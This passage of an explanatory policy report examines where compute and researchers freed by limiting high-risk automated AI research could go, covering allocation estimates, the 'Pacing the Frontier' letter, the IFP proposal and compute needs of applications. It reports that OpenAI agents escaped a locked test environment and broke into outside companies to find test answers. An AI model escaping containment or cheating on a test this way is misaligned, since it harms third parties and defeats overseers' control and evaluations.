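# How the US government could redirect computing power and researchers released from high-risk AI research

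## What would be freed, and why is its next use in question?

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on computing power and skilled staff, both of which are scarce. They use both to serve customers and to develop stronger models. In 2026 several groups proposed that the US government prepare to limit the riskiest work on stronger models, especially research that AI systems do themselves. Such a limit would free some chips and researchers for other uses, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications in fields like medicine, or working on safety. The proposals are vague about how to choose among these uses and whether the government should have a say. As of December 2026 no federal threshold for risky research is in force, so nobody has had to make this choice yet.

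### How an AI company uses its chips and staff

*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, usually counted in chip-hours. Its most familiar use is *inference*, running a trained model to produce an answer or an action. When a law firm pays an AI company to have a model summarise its contracts, the company is doing *external inference*, which serves outside customers and brings in revenue. When the company's own engineers have a model write their code or analyse their data, that is *internal inference*. The same chips and model can be used for both.

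*Capability research* is the work that makes models more capable. Its best-known part is training, in which chips adjust a model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the final training runs, which produce the finished models, were a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier also run many experiments, because they have many plausible ideas and must find out which ones work at scale, while a company further behind can learn the answers from the leaders. Generating training data also takes compute, as does the internal inference that supports this work. A rule that covered only large training runs would therefore miss much of what a company does to improve its models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly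 evenly between research and inference, with a larger share going to research the year before.

Two other uses draw on the same chips. *Safety research* is work on making AI systems reliable, monitored and under human control. *Applied AI development* means building a product or a specialised system for a particular use without raising general capabilities. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a standard example. Applications overlap with inference. Building something like AlphaFold takes its own experiments and training runs, but people then need inference to use it. Many applications also come from outside firms that pay for access to a general model and build on it, and the AI company counts their use as external inference.

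Staff divide along similar lines. Some choose and design experiments, others keep training runs and customer services going, and others build products. AI running on chips can now do part of the researchers' job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, each done either by human researchers or by compute running copies of the best available AI. In the model, better AI can do a larger share of the tasks and gets more done per unit of compute. The model assumes that this share never reaches 100 percent, so some work always remains for people.

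That model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and those may be the tighter limit. A company might need fewer experiments if its AI thought longer about which ones to run. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, examined this using Anthropic's model Opus 5.0. Across four settings for how much the model thinks, more thinking made experimental compute more efficient. However, the top setting was only 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the one below it, at 53 percent more total cost, and the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. If internal inference can even partly replace experiments, a limit on either one would shift some effort to the other and free less than it seems to.

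Chips appear to move fairly easily among these uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned stock listing. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its chips "a single, fungible pool" and says it shifts them between research, building models, paying customers and its own internal needs. It also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

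### Automated AI research and the worry about it

*Automated AI research* is capability research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. People worry about it because a better model does faster research, which produces the next model sooner. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) expresses the speed of progress as φ(F) × (xK)^ε. Here xK is the compute that goes to research, ε is how strongly speed responds to it (at ε = ½, four times the compute doubles the speed), and φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. In Gan's scenario, φ grows tenfold between the point where AI fully automates software engineering and the point where it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes three dangers if progress did speed up like that. AI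 could gain the ability to help with, say, engineering a virus before anyone had built defences. Companies' methods for monitoring and controlling their models could fall behind the models, while humans had less oversight of how the next ones were developed. One company could end up using systems far stronger than anything the public has, which would give it a great deal of power. Each step is open to doubt. The tenfold figure is an assumption. Compute for experiments may run short, research may yield less for each further unit of effort, or gains in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, may not carry over to messier work. Full automation might then only keep progress on its present trend. As of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper line, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speed-up. Fist and colleagues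 consider the dangers plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate on existing evidence.

### The open letter of July 2026

The call for the government to prepare came from inside the companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) gives a timeline of what led up to it. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,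 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by August 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. On the first day, they made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a count based on LinkedIn headcounts that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

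According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and society may need the option to slow development. But competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." Some critics thought the letter too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, called it soft-pedalling. Others saw even the groundwork for coordination as a step towards international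 tyranny.

The signatories did not discuss the chips and people that a slower frontier would release. Within about a week, *How to pace the US frontier*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, raised the question. The paper uses *pacing* to mean influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. It notes that many ways of doing this cut the compute a company can use for research but leave open what the company does with that compute instead. The company could mainly either earn revenue from it, most simply by serving existing models to customers, or do safety research. The government could set a minimum share for each, but the scheme has no separate category for applied development.

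### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, published a report by Fist and colleagues on August 6, 2026. The report begins by splitting the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response.

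Fist and colleagues find empirical support for the first claim. They cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, and a METR forecast that AI will be doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. They also cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement and human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar number of days. That comparison included only two humans, and much of the other evidence also comes from the companies. Fist and colleagues say that the claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument.

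They favour preparing anyway, partly because of the size of the possible harm and partly for political reasons. If something goes badly wrong and no plan exists, they expect the public to demand action and politicians to choose a crude measure, such as the ban on new data centers that some members of Congress have already proposed. A ban would restrict compute for customers and applications as well as for risky research.

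Fist and colleagues propose an if-then plan, in which the "if" is a threshold. Someone first has to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. This step matters a lot because the plan uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI to accelerate AI research, even a programmer accepting a suggested line of code. The threshold would single out *high-risk AI research* and leave the rest alone. Fist and colleagues do not say whether it should depend on how fast research is going, the kind of capability it aims at, or something else, but they hope a concrete threshold would make agreement easier. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual gives up little by accepting a limit they think no company will ever reach.

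The "then" is a set of incentives. Once a company's research exceeded the threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources out of the high-risk activities and towards one of two ends:

- *Diffusion*, the spread of existing AI capabilities into use across the economy and government. Compute and talent would go to inference and to the development of new applications.
- Work that would make further automation safer. This could be safety research on the models themselves, or it could be societal resilience, meaning defences such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity that limit the damage when someone misuses AI or loses control of it.

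Research below the threshold would continue, and Fist and colleagues stress that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. It is less clear how firm the response would be above the threshold. In their summary, exceeding a threshold leads to incentives. In the detailed recommendation, it would "trigger consideration" of efforts to reallocate, under guidelines that a government testing body would draw up in advance with the companies. The Institute for Progress noted that, as of August, the government and the companies had neither specified nor agreed on any such guidelines. The institute was not arguing that current automation already justified putting the approach into practice.

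They also set five criteria for any policy in this area. It should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. minimise any slowdown in the diffusion of existing AI capabilities, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
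5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

These criteria were written for preparatory measures, but they are also relevant to freed resources. The criterion on diffusion counts against letting chips sit idle. It doesn't help choose between inference and applications, since both spread AI into use. The criterion on misuse is a reason to hesitate before letting an agency decide which company's project gets the chips.

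In a list of complex questions that pacing raises, the Institute for Progress asks how best to allocate the resources that would otherwise speed up AI research, and whether the US government should "seek to influence this." It answers neither question. Elsewhere it writes that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a reallocation across agencies, companies and markets, which suggests that the government should. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for a general audience, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if the government implements it badly. The institute also always mentions inference and new applications together, without indicating how much should go to each.

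### Three decisions

"Pacing" can refer to three separate decisions: whether to restrict research at all, where the freed resources should go, and who gets to choose. Answering one does not settle the others. Congress could forbid some kinds of research and let each company decide how to use its spare chips. Someone who opposes every restriction could still want the government to buy more inference for hospitals. Some proposals combine the decisions. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers. With that rule, the government would restrict research and also decide for the company where the freed compute goes.

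Whether to restrict high-risk AI research is the most contested of the three questions, and companies are unlikely to settle it by themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, in which Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this and shows no intention of slowing down alone. But readers can consider where the chips and researchers should go, and who should decide, by supposing that a restriction is in force, without first agreeing that it is wise.

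## How much compute could be moved?

A limit on capability research can free only the compute that this research now uses. At OpenAI and Anthropic, it probably used half or more of the total compute in 2025. The figures behind this estimate come from press leaks, securities filings and one week of Anthropic's own data, and they measure different things.

### What goes to research and what goes to customers

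Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic spent 60 percent of its 2025 compute budget on research and 40 percent on serving customers. Epoch AI started from a report in The Information that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion training its models, and took this as the cost of all its research compute. The same report gave a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies that serving customers cost about $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rely on second-hand accounts of the company's finances. Its estimate for OpenAI in the same year was closer to an even split.

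Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published firmer numbers when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax put 79 percent of its compute spending into research in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai put in 95 percent in the first half of that year. But their revenues in those periods were only $53 million and $27 million, so they had few customers to serve and are a poor guide to the leading developers.

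The 2025 figures are already out of date. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, more than it spent on cloud compute in all of 2025. That total comes from the company's securities filings and includes compute for both research and serving customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts revenue at 1.72 times compute spending for the quarter in its profile *Anthropic*, but warns that this ratio does not establish a gross margin.

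Epoch AI's method for 2025 doesn't work with the new numbers. With third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, a 40 percent margin would mean that serving customers cost $10.2 billion, more than the whole compute bill of $9.863 billion. The margin has probably risen, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. If it is now 60 percent, serving customers accounts for about 69 percent of the bill, and if it is 80 percent, about 34 percent. So the filings don't show whether most of Anthropic's compute now goes to research or to customers.

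Sales have grown very fast, which gives AI companies a reason to shift chips from research to serving customers. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to raise research compute in proportion, because the researchers will have more ideas to test.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research compute and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how Anthropic splits its total compute between research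 and customers.

A narrow threshold might free little compute. If the Institute for Progress's threshold covered exactly the 12 percent of research compute that Anthropic counted as AI-driven, and research still took 60 percent of the company's compute, the limit would free about 7 percent of the total. A definition that included every experiment an AI helped to plan would free much more, and the automated share will probably grow.

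### A worked example

A broad limit would free far more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check it, which it calls a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). It also proposes moving compute out of capability research. The paper illustrates the plan with a sample disclosure, and the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the full breakdown after the move. The figures are invented.

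| Use | Before (% of compute) | After (% of compute) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 | +32 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 | +7 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 | −45 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 | +7 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Safeguard classifiers are models that watch for misuse. The second row is compute that served customers and also produced conversations the company used to train a new model. Dean and Larsen label this compute "trained on" and count it towards capability research, which raises that category's share from 64 to 66 percent before the move and from 19 to 20 percent after it. One of their captions describes the 2 percent as part of the 19 percent for customers, but then the categories add up to only 98 percent. They add up to 100 if the 2 percent is separate. The 1 percent in the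 "after" column follows from the same arithmetic.

Of the 46 points that leave capability research, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to other research. This is almost exactly the result of multiplying each remaining use by about 2.7, so the use that was largest before the limit gets most of the freed compute. The example therefore doesn't reflect any judgement about where the compute would do the most good.

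The disclosure categories do not list applied AI development separately. Products that outside firms build on the company's model fall under serving customers. If the AI company builds a specialised medical system itself, the work counts as other research, provided that it does little for general capabilities. That category also includes safety research and accounts for 11 percent of compute, but the disclosure would not show how much went to each. If the system does improve general capabilities, it counts as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition, and the limit would apply. A government that wanted more applications therefore could not tell from these categories whether it was getting them.

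The example also assumes a company that uses a larger share of its compute for research than Anthropic or OpenAI did in 2025, according to estimates. Its capability research uses more than three times as much compute as its customers do. The estimated ratio of research to customer use was about 1.5 to 1 at Anthropic and about even at OpenAI. If nearly all of that research counts as capability research, cutting it to 20 percent of total compute would have freed about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute and 30 percent of OpenAI's.

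### Compared with ordinary growth

At recent growth rates, an AI company can add computing power equal to thirty or forty percent of its chips within a few months. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute about tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company growing fourfold a year adds 46 percent to its compute in a little over three months, and one growing threefold does so in about four.

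Customers would wait longer than that for the same benefit, because they get only part of each new batch of chips. The table below shows how long ordinary growth would take to give them as much compute as the reallocation would, if the company kept dividing its compute as before. For the two real companies, the table assumes that customers receive all the freed compute.

| Starting point | Points freed by a cut to 20% | Increase in compute for customers | Months of growth that would do the same |
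|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's example | 46 | 2.7 times | 9 to 11 |
| Anthropic, 2025 estimate | 40 | 2 times | 6 to 8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 estimate | 30 | 1.6 times | 4 to 5 |

The lower number of months is for fourfold annual growth and the higher one is for threefold. So a deep cut in research would get customers the same compute between four months and a year sooner. The gain still matters because it comes on top of growth. For as long as the limit holds and total compute grows as before, customers have 1.6 to 2.7 times the compute they would otherwise have had. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the gain in Dean and Larsen's example would equal about 17 months of growth.

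Growth also makes the change easier. If the company in the example froze its capability research at the present number of chips and gave every new chip to other work, its total compute would have to grow 3.3-fold for the frozen part to fall from 66 to 20 percent. That would take 10 to 13 months at recent growth rates. With about a year's notice, the company could therefore meet the limit without switching any research chips to other work. If the limit took effect at once, it would have to convert chips it already had.

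### The size of the freed compute nationally

Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent. Even with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably less than half. The rest is used for things like choosing advertisements and videos, running smaller developers' models, and generating images.

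If OpenAI and Anthropic had each moved 30 to 46 percent of their compute at that point, the freed chips would have been roughly 5 to 9 percent of the world total. Moving 46 percent of the compute at all five labs would have freed less than 23 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's figures cover the whole world. The freed share of American compute would be larger, to the extent that these companies' chips are in American data centers.

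The amounts are large in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent credible interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100s by how many basic calculations they can do per second. Thirty percent of OpenAI's total would be about 520,000 H100s, compared with about 300,000 at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, one of the best-known AI data centers.

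OpenAI and Anthropic's share of compute is probably rising, because they have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two start at 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world, which doubles their share in two and a half years. If that continues, a later limit on high-risk research would affect a larger part of national compute. But the government doesn't have to wait for a limit if it wants more AI in hospitals or agencies. More than half of the chips are already outside these companies, though much of that capacity is committed under long-term contracts.

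### How easily research chips can serve customers

Some research compute could serve customers with hardly any conversion. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes coding agents, evaluations, and models' attempts at practice tasks during trial-and-error training. The chips doing this work already run a finished or nearly finished model, so the company would only have to load the public model and send the chips customers' requests instead.

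Chips used for large training runs can also switch to serving models, but their usefulness for serving depends heavily on their memory. A model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and for each piece the chips must read the model's internal numbers and a stored record of the conversation from memory. They often spend more time fetching this data than calculating. Long documents and long agent sessions make the stored record bigger, and Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute particularly for this kind of work.

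So counting chips by calculating speed can mislead. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw calculating capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently much better at running agents than their calculating speed suggests. If a company gave up its oldest research chips and kept the newest, customers would gain less than the headline percentage. The old chips would still be used, however. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, by Second Thoughts (2026), reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100s had begun to soar because there was enough demand to use every available chip, old or new.

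Networking is less of an obstacle when moving compute from training to serving models than the reverse. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections across a whole building. Serving a model requires fast connections only within each group of chips that holds a copy. A training cluster can therefore serve customers, though part of its expensive network would go unused. A site built only for serving may lack the network for a large training run, but it could still handle small experiments and practice attempts.

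Location matters for some customers. Developers can train a model wherever power is cheap, but running it in a distant data center adds a short delay to every reply. People may notice the delay when using a voice assistant, but not when an agent works for an hour. Legal limits on where data may go are a bigger problem for some hospitals, banks and governments, which cannot use spare chips in countries where their data is not allowed.

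Software must also suit the chips it runs on. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a program written for one kind does not run efficiently on another without extra work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system the company built to decide which jobs run on which chips across its cloud providers. Anthropic says this took "years of significant investment". Conversion would be slower for a company without such a system.

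Customer demand rises and falls over the day, so a company needs enough chips for the peak. It can now use the spare chips for research in quiet hours. Under a strict limit it could do much less of that, and some converted chips would probably sit idle unless customers had work that could wait until night. Dean and Larsen assume that 7 percent of compute is idle both before and after the move, which may be optimistic.

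A sudden ban on research would leave Anthropic with the same compute bills and a great deal of extra capacity to sell. The company rents most of its compute, on contracts that Forlini reports last from one to 20 years. According to Sacra, it had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, against $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet booked. Most of its customers "can walk at any time", according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

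The same flexibility would let a company reverse the move quickly. To return chips in its own pool to research, it would only have to stop one job and load another, which probably takes hours or days. Customers who can leave at any time do little to prevent this. Compute that a cloud partner uses to sell the company's models is harder to recover. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and be unable to return them to research. They made up only about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If the government wanted freed chips to keep serving customers, it would have a better chance with chips used by a partner than with those the company can quickly reassign.

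## Does more inference or more application development do more good?

Using a freed chip to run an existing model for a customer does some good straight away, while using it to develop applications does none until people have built and tested something. Every chip that runs the finished application may then do more good than before. Which use does more good depends mainly on how short customers are of compute, and on whether developers lack chips or something else.

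### A two-period model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 chips already serve customers and a limit on research frees 100 more. In the first period, *a* of the freed chips go to developing applications and the other 100 − *a* serve customers. In the second period, all 200 chips serve customers, who can now use whatever the developers built.

Customers do their most valuable work first, so each extra chip is worth a little less than the one before. Let the value of the *x*th chip be 1 − *x*/D, where D is the number of chips at which customers run out of useful work. Development also has diminishing returns, because developers start with their best ideas. Suppose that devoting *a* chips to development raises the value of each chip in the second period by 0.025√*a*, so quadrupling those chips doubles the improvement. With 200 chips in the second period and a 20 percent discount for the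 wait and the risk of failure, the total gain is 0.8 × 200 × 0.025√*a*, or 4√*a*.

At the best split, the last chip in each use adds the same value. If it added more in development, moving another chip there would do more good. The last development chip adds 2/√*a*, which is the slope of 4√*a*, and the last inference chip adds 1 − (200 − *a*)/D. The best split therefore satisfies:

1 − (200 − *a*)/D = 2/√*a*

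In a shortage, D might be 400, meaning customers could use twice as many chips as exist. With ample capacity, D might be 200, meaning customers would have just enough useful work to occupy every freed chip.

| | Shortage (D = 400) | Ample capacity (D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Value if all freed chips do inference | 62.5 | 25 |
| Value if all freed chips develop applications | 40 | 40 |
| Best split (inference / development) | 86 / 14 | 46 / 54 |
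| Value of the best split | 70.2 | 47.1 |

The values exclude the work that the original 100 chips do in the first period and the work that all 200 chips would do in the second period without new applications, because the split affects neither.

A shortage favours inference, but some development is worthwhile even then, because the first few development chips go to the best ideas. If applications turn out half as useful, the best number of development chips falls from 14 to 4 in the shortage and from 54 to 34 with ample capacity. If each chip can do twice as much work in the second period, and the extra work benefits equally from the applications, the best number rises to 43 in the shortage and 86 with ample capacity. Expecting each chip to do more inference soon is therefore a reason to build applications now.

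The model also assumes that there are enough people to use the development chips. Suppose developers can use only 10 of the 100 chips. The other 90 go to inference, and the total value is 37.4 instead of 47.1. The last inference chip then adds only 0.05, while staff who could put one more chip to work in development would add 0.63. Finding more developers would therefore do much more good than freeing more chips, which would add almost nothing.

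The two options overlap in practice, because outside firms will build more applications when a company sells more inference, even if the company plans none of them.

### Is inference scarce?

In a May 2026 analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI considered two of Nvidia's newest chip types, together about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, and assumed they were running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It estimated that at the end of 2025 these chips could have produced 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that coding agents can make. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there was enough capacity for short requests but possibly too little for long ones. Demand was also growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Li later found that capacity for agents was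 growing 4.6-fold a year, which is still less than half as fast as demand.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI extrapolated part of the demand from how heavily staff at Apple and Meta use AI, and it doesn't know the size of the models serving current demand. If most of the tokens come from small models, generating them takes far fewer chips than the comparison suggests.

The companies have behaved as if they were short of chips. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Its prospectus, which Gan cites, acknowledges that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. In late August OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap on Work and Codex, its coding agent, for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, after dropping the cap earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026). Caps like this are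 weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing for an extra hour of use, which gives the company a reason to ration use even when it has chips to spare.

Rental prices are better evidence, because they show what somebody will pay to rent one more chip. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1. In mid-October, an index of transactions put the older H100 at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Over one week in late November, the price of the newer B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while that of the B300, also newer, fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes'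 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

There are also signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within weeks. In the longer run, the shortage could end because there isn't enough useful work to do. Epoch AI subtitled an October article "The AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers", and asked in the title whether there is work for them.

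On balance, inference remained scarce in late 2026, though less clearly than in the summer. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to an overview updated on November 18 and summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even at $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use rents for about $24,000 a year. At that price, the 520,000 H100-equivalents that make up 30 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would rent for $12.5 billion a year. So many chips arriving at once would lower the price, but it would have to fall a long way before the chips were worthless. These conditions are closer to the model's shortage column than to its ample one.

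### What gets cheaper without intervention

The cost of an AI answer can fall even while chip prices rise, because each new generation of models needs less computing for the same result. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

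*The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study, found a slower decline, with the price of a given level of performance falling five- to tenfold a year.

These rates make a reallocation of chips look less urgent. In the earlier examples, moving freed compute to customers gave them between 1.6 and 2.7 times as much inference. At Roodman's rate, falling costs give a customer with a fixed task the same increase in two to five months. If costs fall fivefold a year, it takes between three and a half and seven and a half months. A hospital that can't afford to have AI summarise its records this spring may be able to afford it by the autumn, whatever the government does.

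But many customers move to stronger models and give them longer jobs rather than keeping to fixed tasks. *The Price of Progress* found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even though the price of reaching any given score fell, because the newest models use so much more computing per question. The benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check, so Roodman's rate may not hold for work like managing a patient's treatment, where a cheap model's mistakes are harder to notice.

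A limit on research could also slow the decline in the price of using AI models. *The Price of Progress* attributes this decline to competition, better hardware and better algorithms, and estimates that algorithms contribute about a threefold reduction each year. AI companies develop many of those algorithms in the research departments that a limit would affect. Customers would keep more of these savings if the threshold exempted work that only makes existing models cheaper to run. Without that exemption, they might receive the freed chips but lose some of the savings they would otherwise have had.

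### What applications have needed

The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is among the strongest evidence that an application can do good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

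The trial needed very little compute. Even if one chip had spent a minute on each woman's images, the roughly 53,000 screenings with AI would have taken under 900 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,400 at the October price of an H100. But the first women joined in April 2021 and the full results didn't appear until January 2026, partly because the researchers had to wait to see who developed cancer between screenings, and more chips would not have shortened that wait.

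Weather forecasting is a faster case, because forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers part of one season, and a different mix of storms could change the margin.

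Price and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained GenCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, on 32 of Google's AI chips in about five days, or 3,840 chip-hours. One chip can then produce a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes, so fifty alternative forecasts take less than seven chip-hours. The paper has 12 authors. The data were much harder to obtain because they depended on observations that public agencies had spent decades making. GenCast learned from four decades of reconstructed global weather, and DeepMind also trained the hurricane model on records of nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years.

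AlphaFold, the Institute for Progress's own example of an application, fits the same pattern. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes training the final system in about 11 days on 64 older Google chips. About eight H100s have the same raw calculating speed, so training took the equivalent of roughly 2,100 H100-hours, or under $6,000 at October prices. The system learned from about 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Determining a single structure can take months or years.

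The compute used for AlphaFold's final training run doesn't include the failed experiments before it. If the whole project used a hundred times as much, it took about 211,000 H100-hours. OpenAI's 520,000 freed H100-equivalents could do that much work in 24 minutes, so using them all for a year would take more than 21,000 such projects. The AlphaFold paper has 34 authors, so at that staffing the projects would need over 700,000 specialists. AlphaFold is small by present standards, but even if each project used a hundred times more compute again, using the chips for a year would take more than 200 projects and over 7,000 specialists, along with data and a way to test each result.

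### When people have access and the benefit doesn't follow

Three trials in 2026 gave students access to AI tutors, with very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led their classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). The stronger students gained most.

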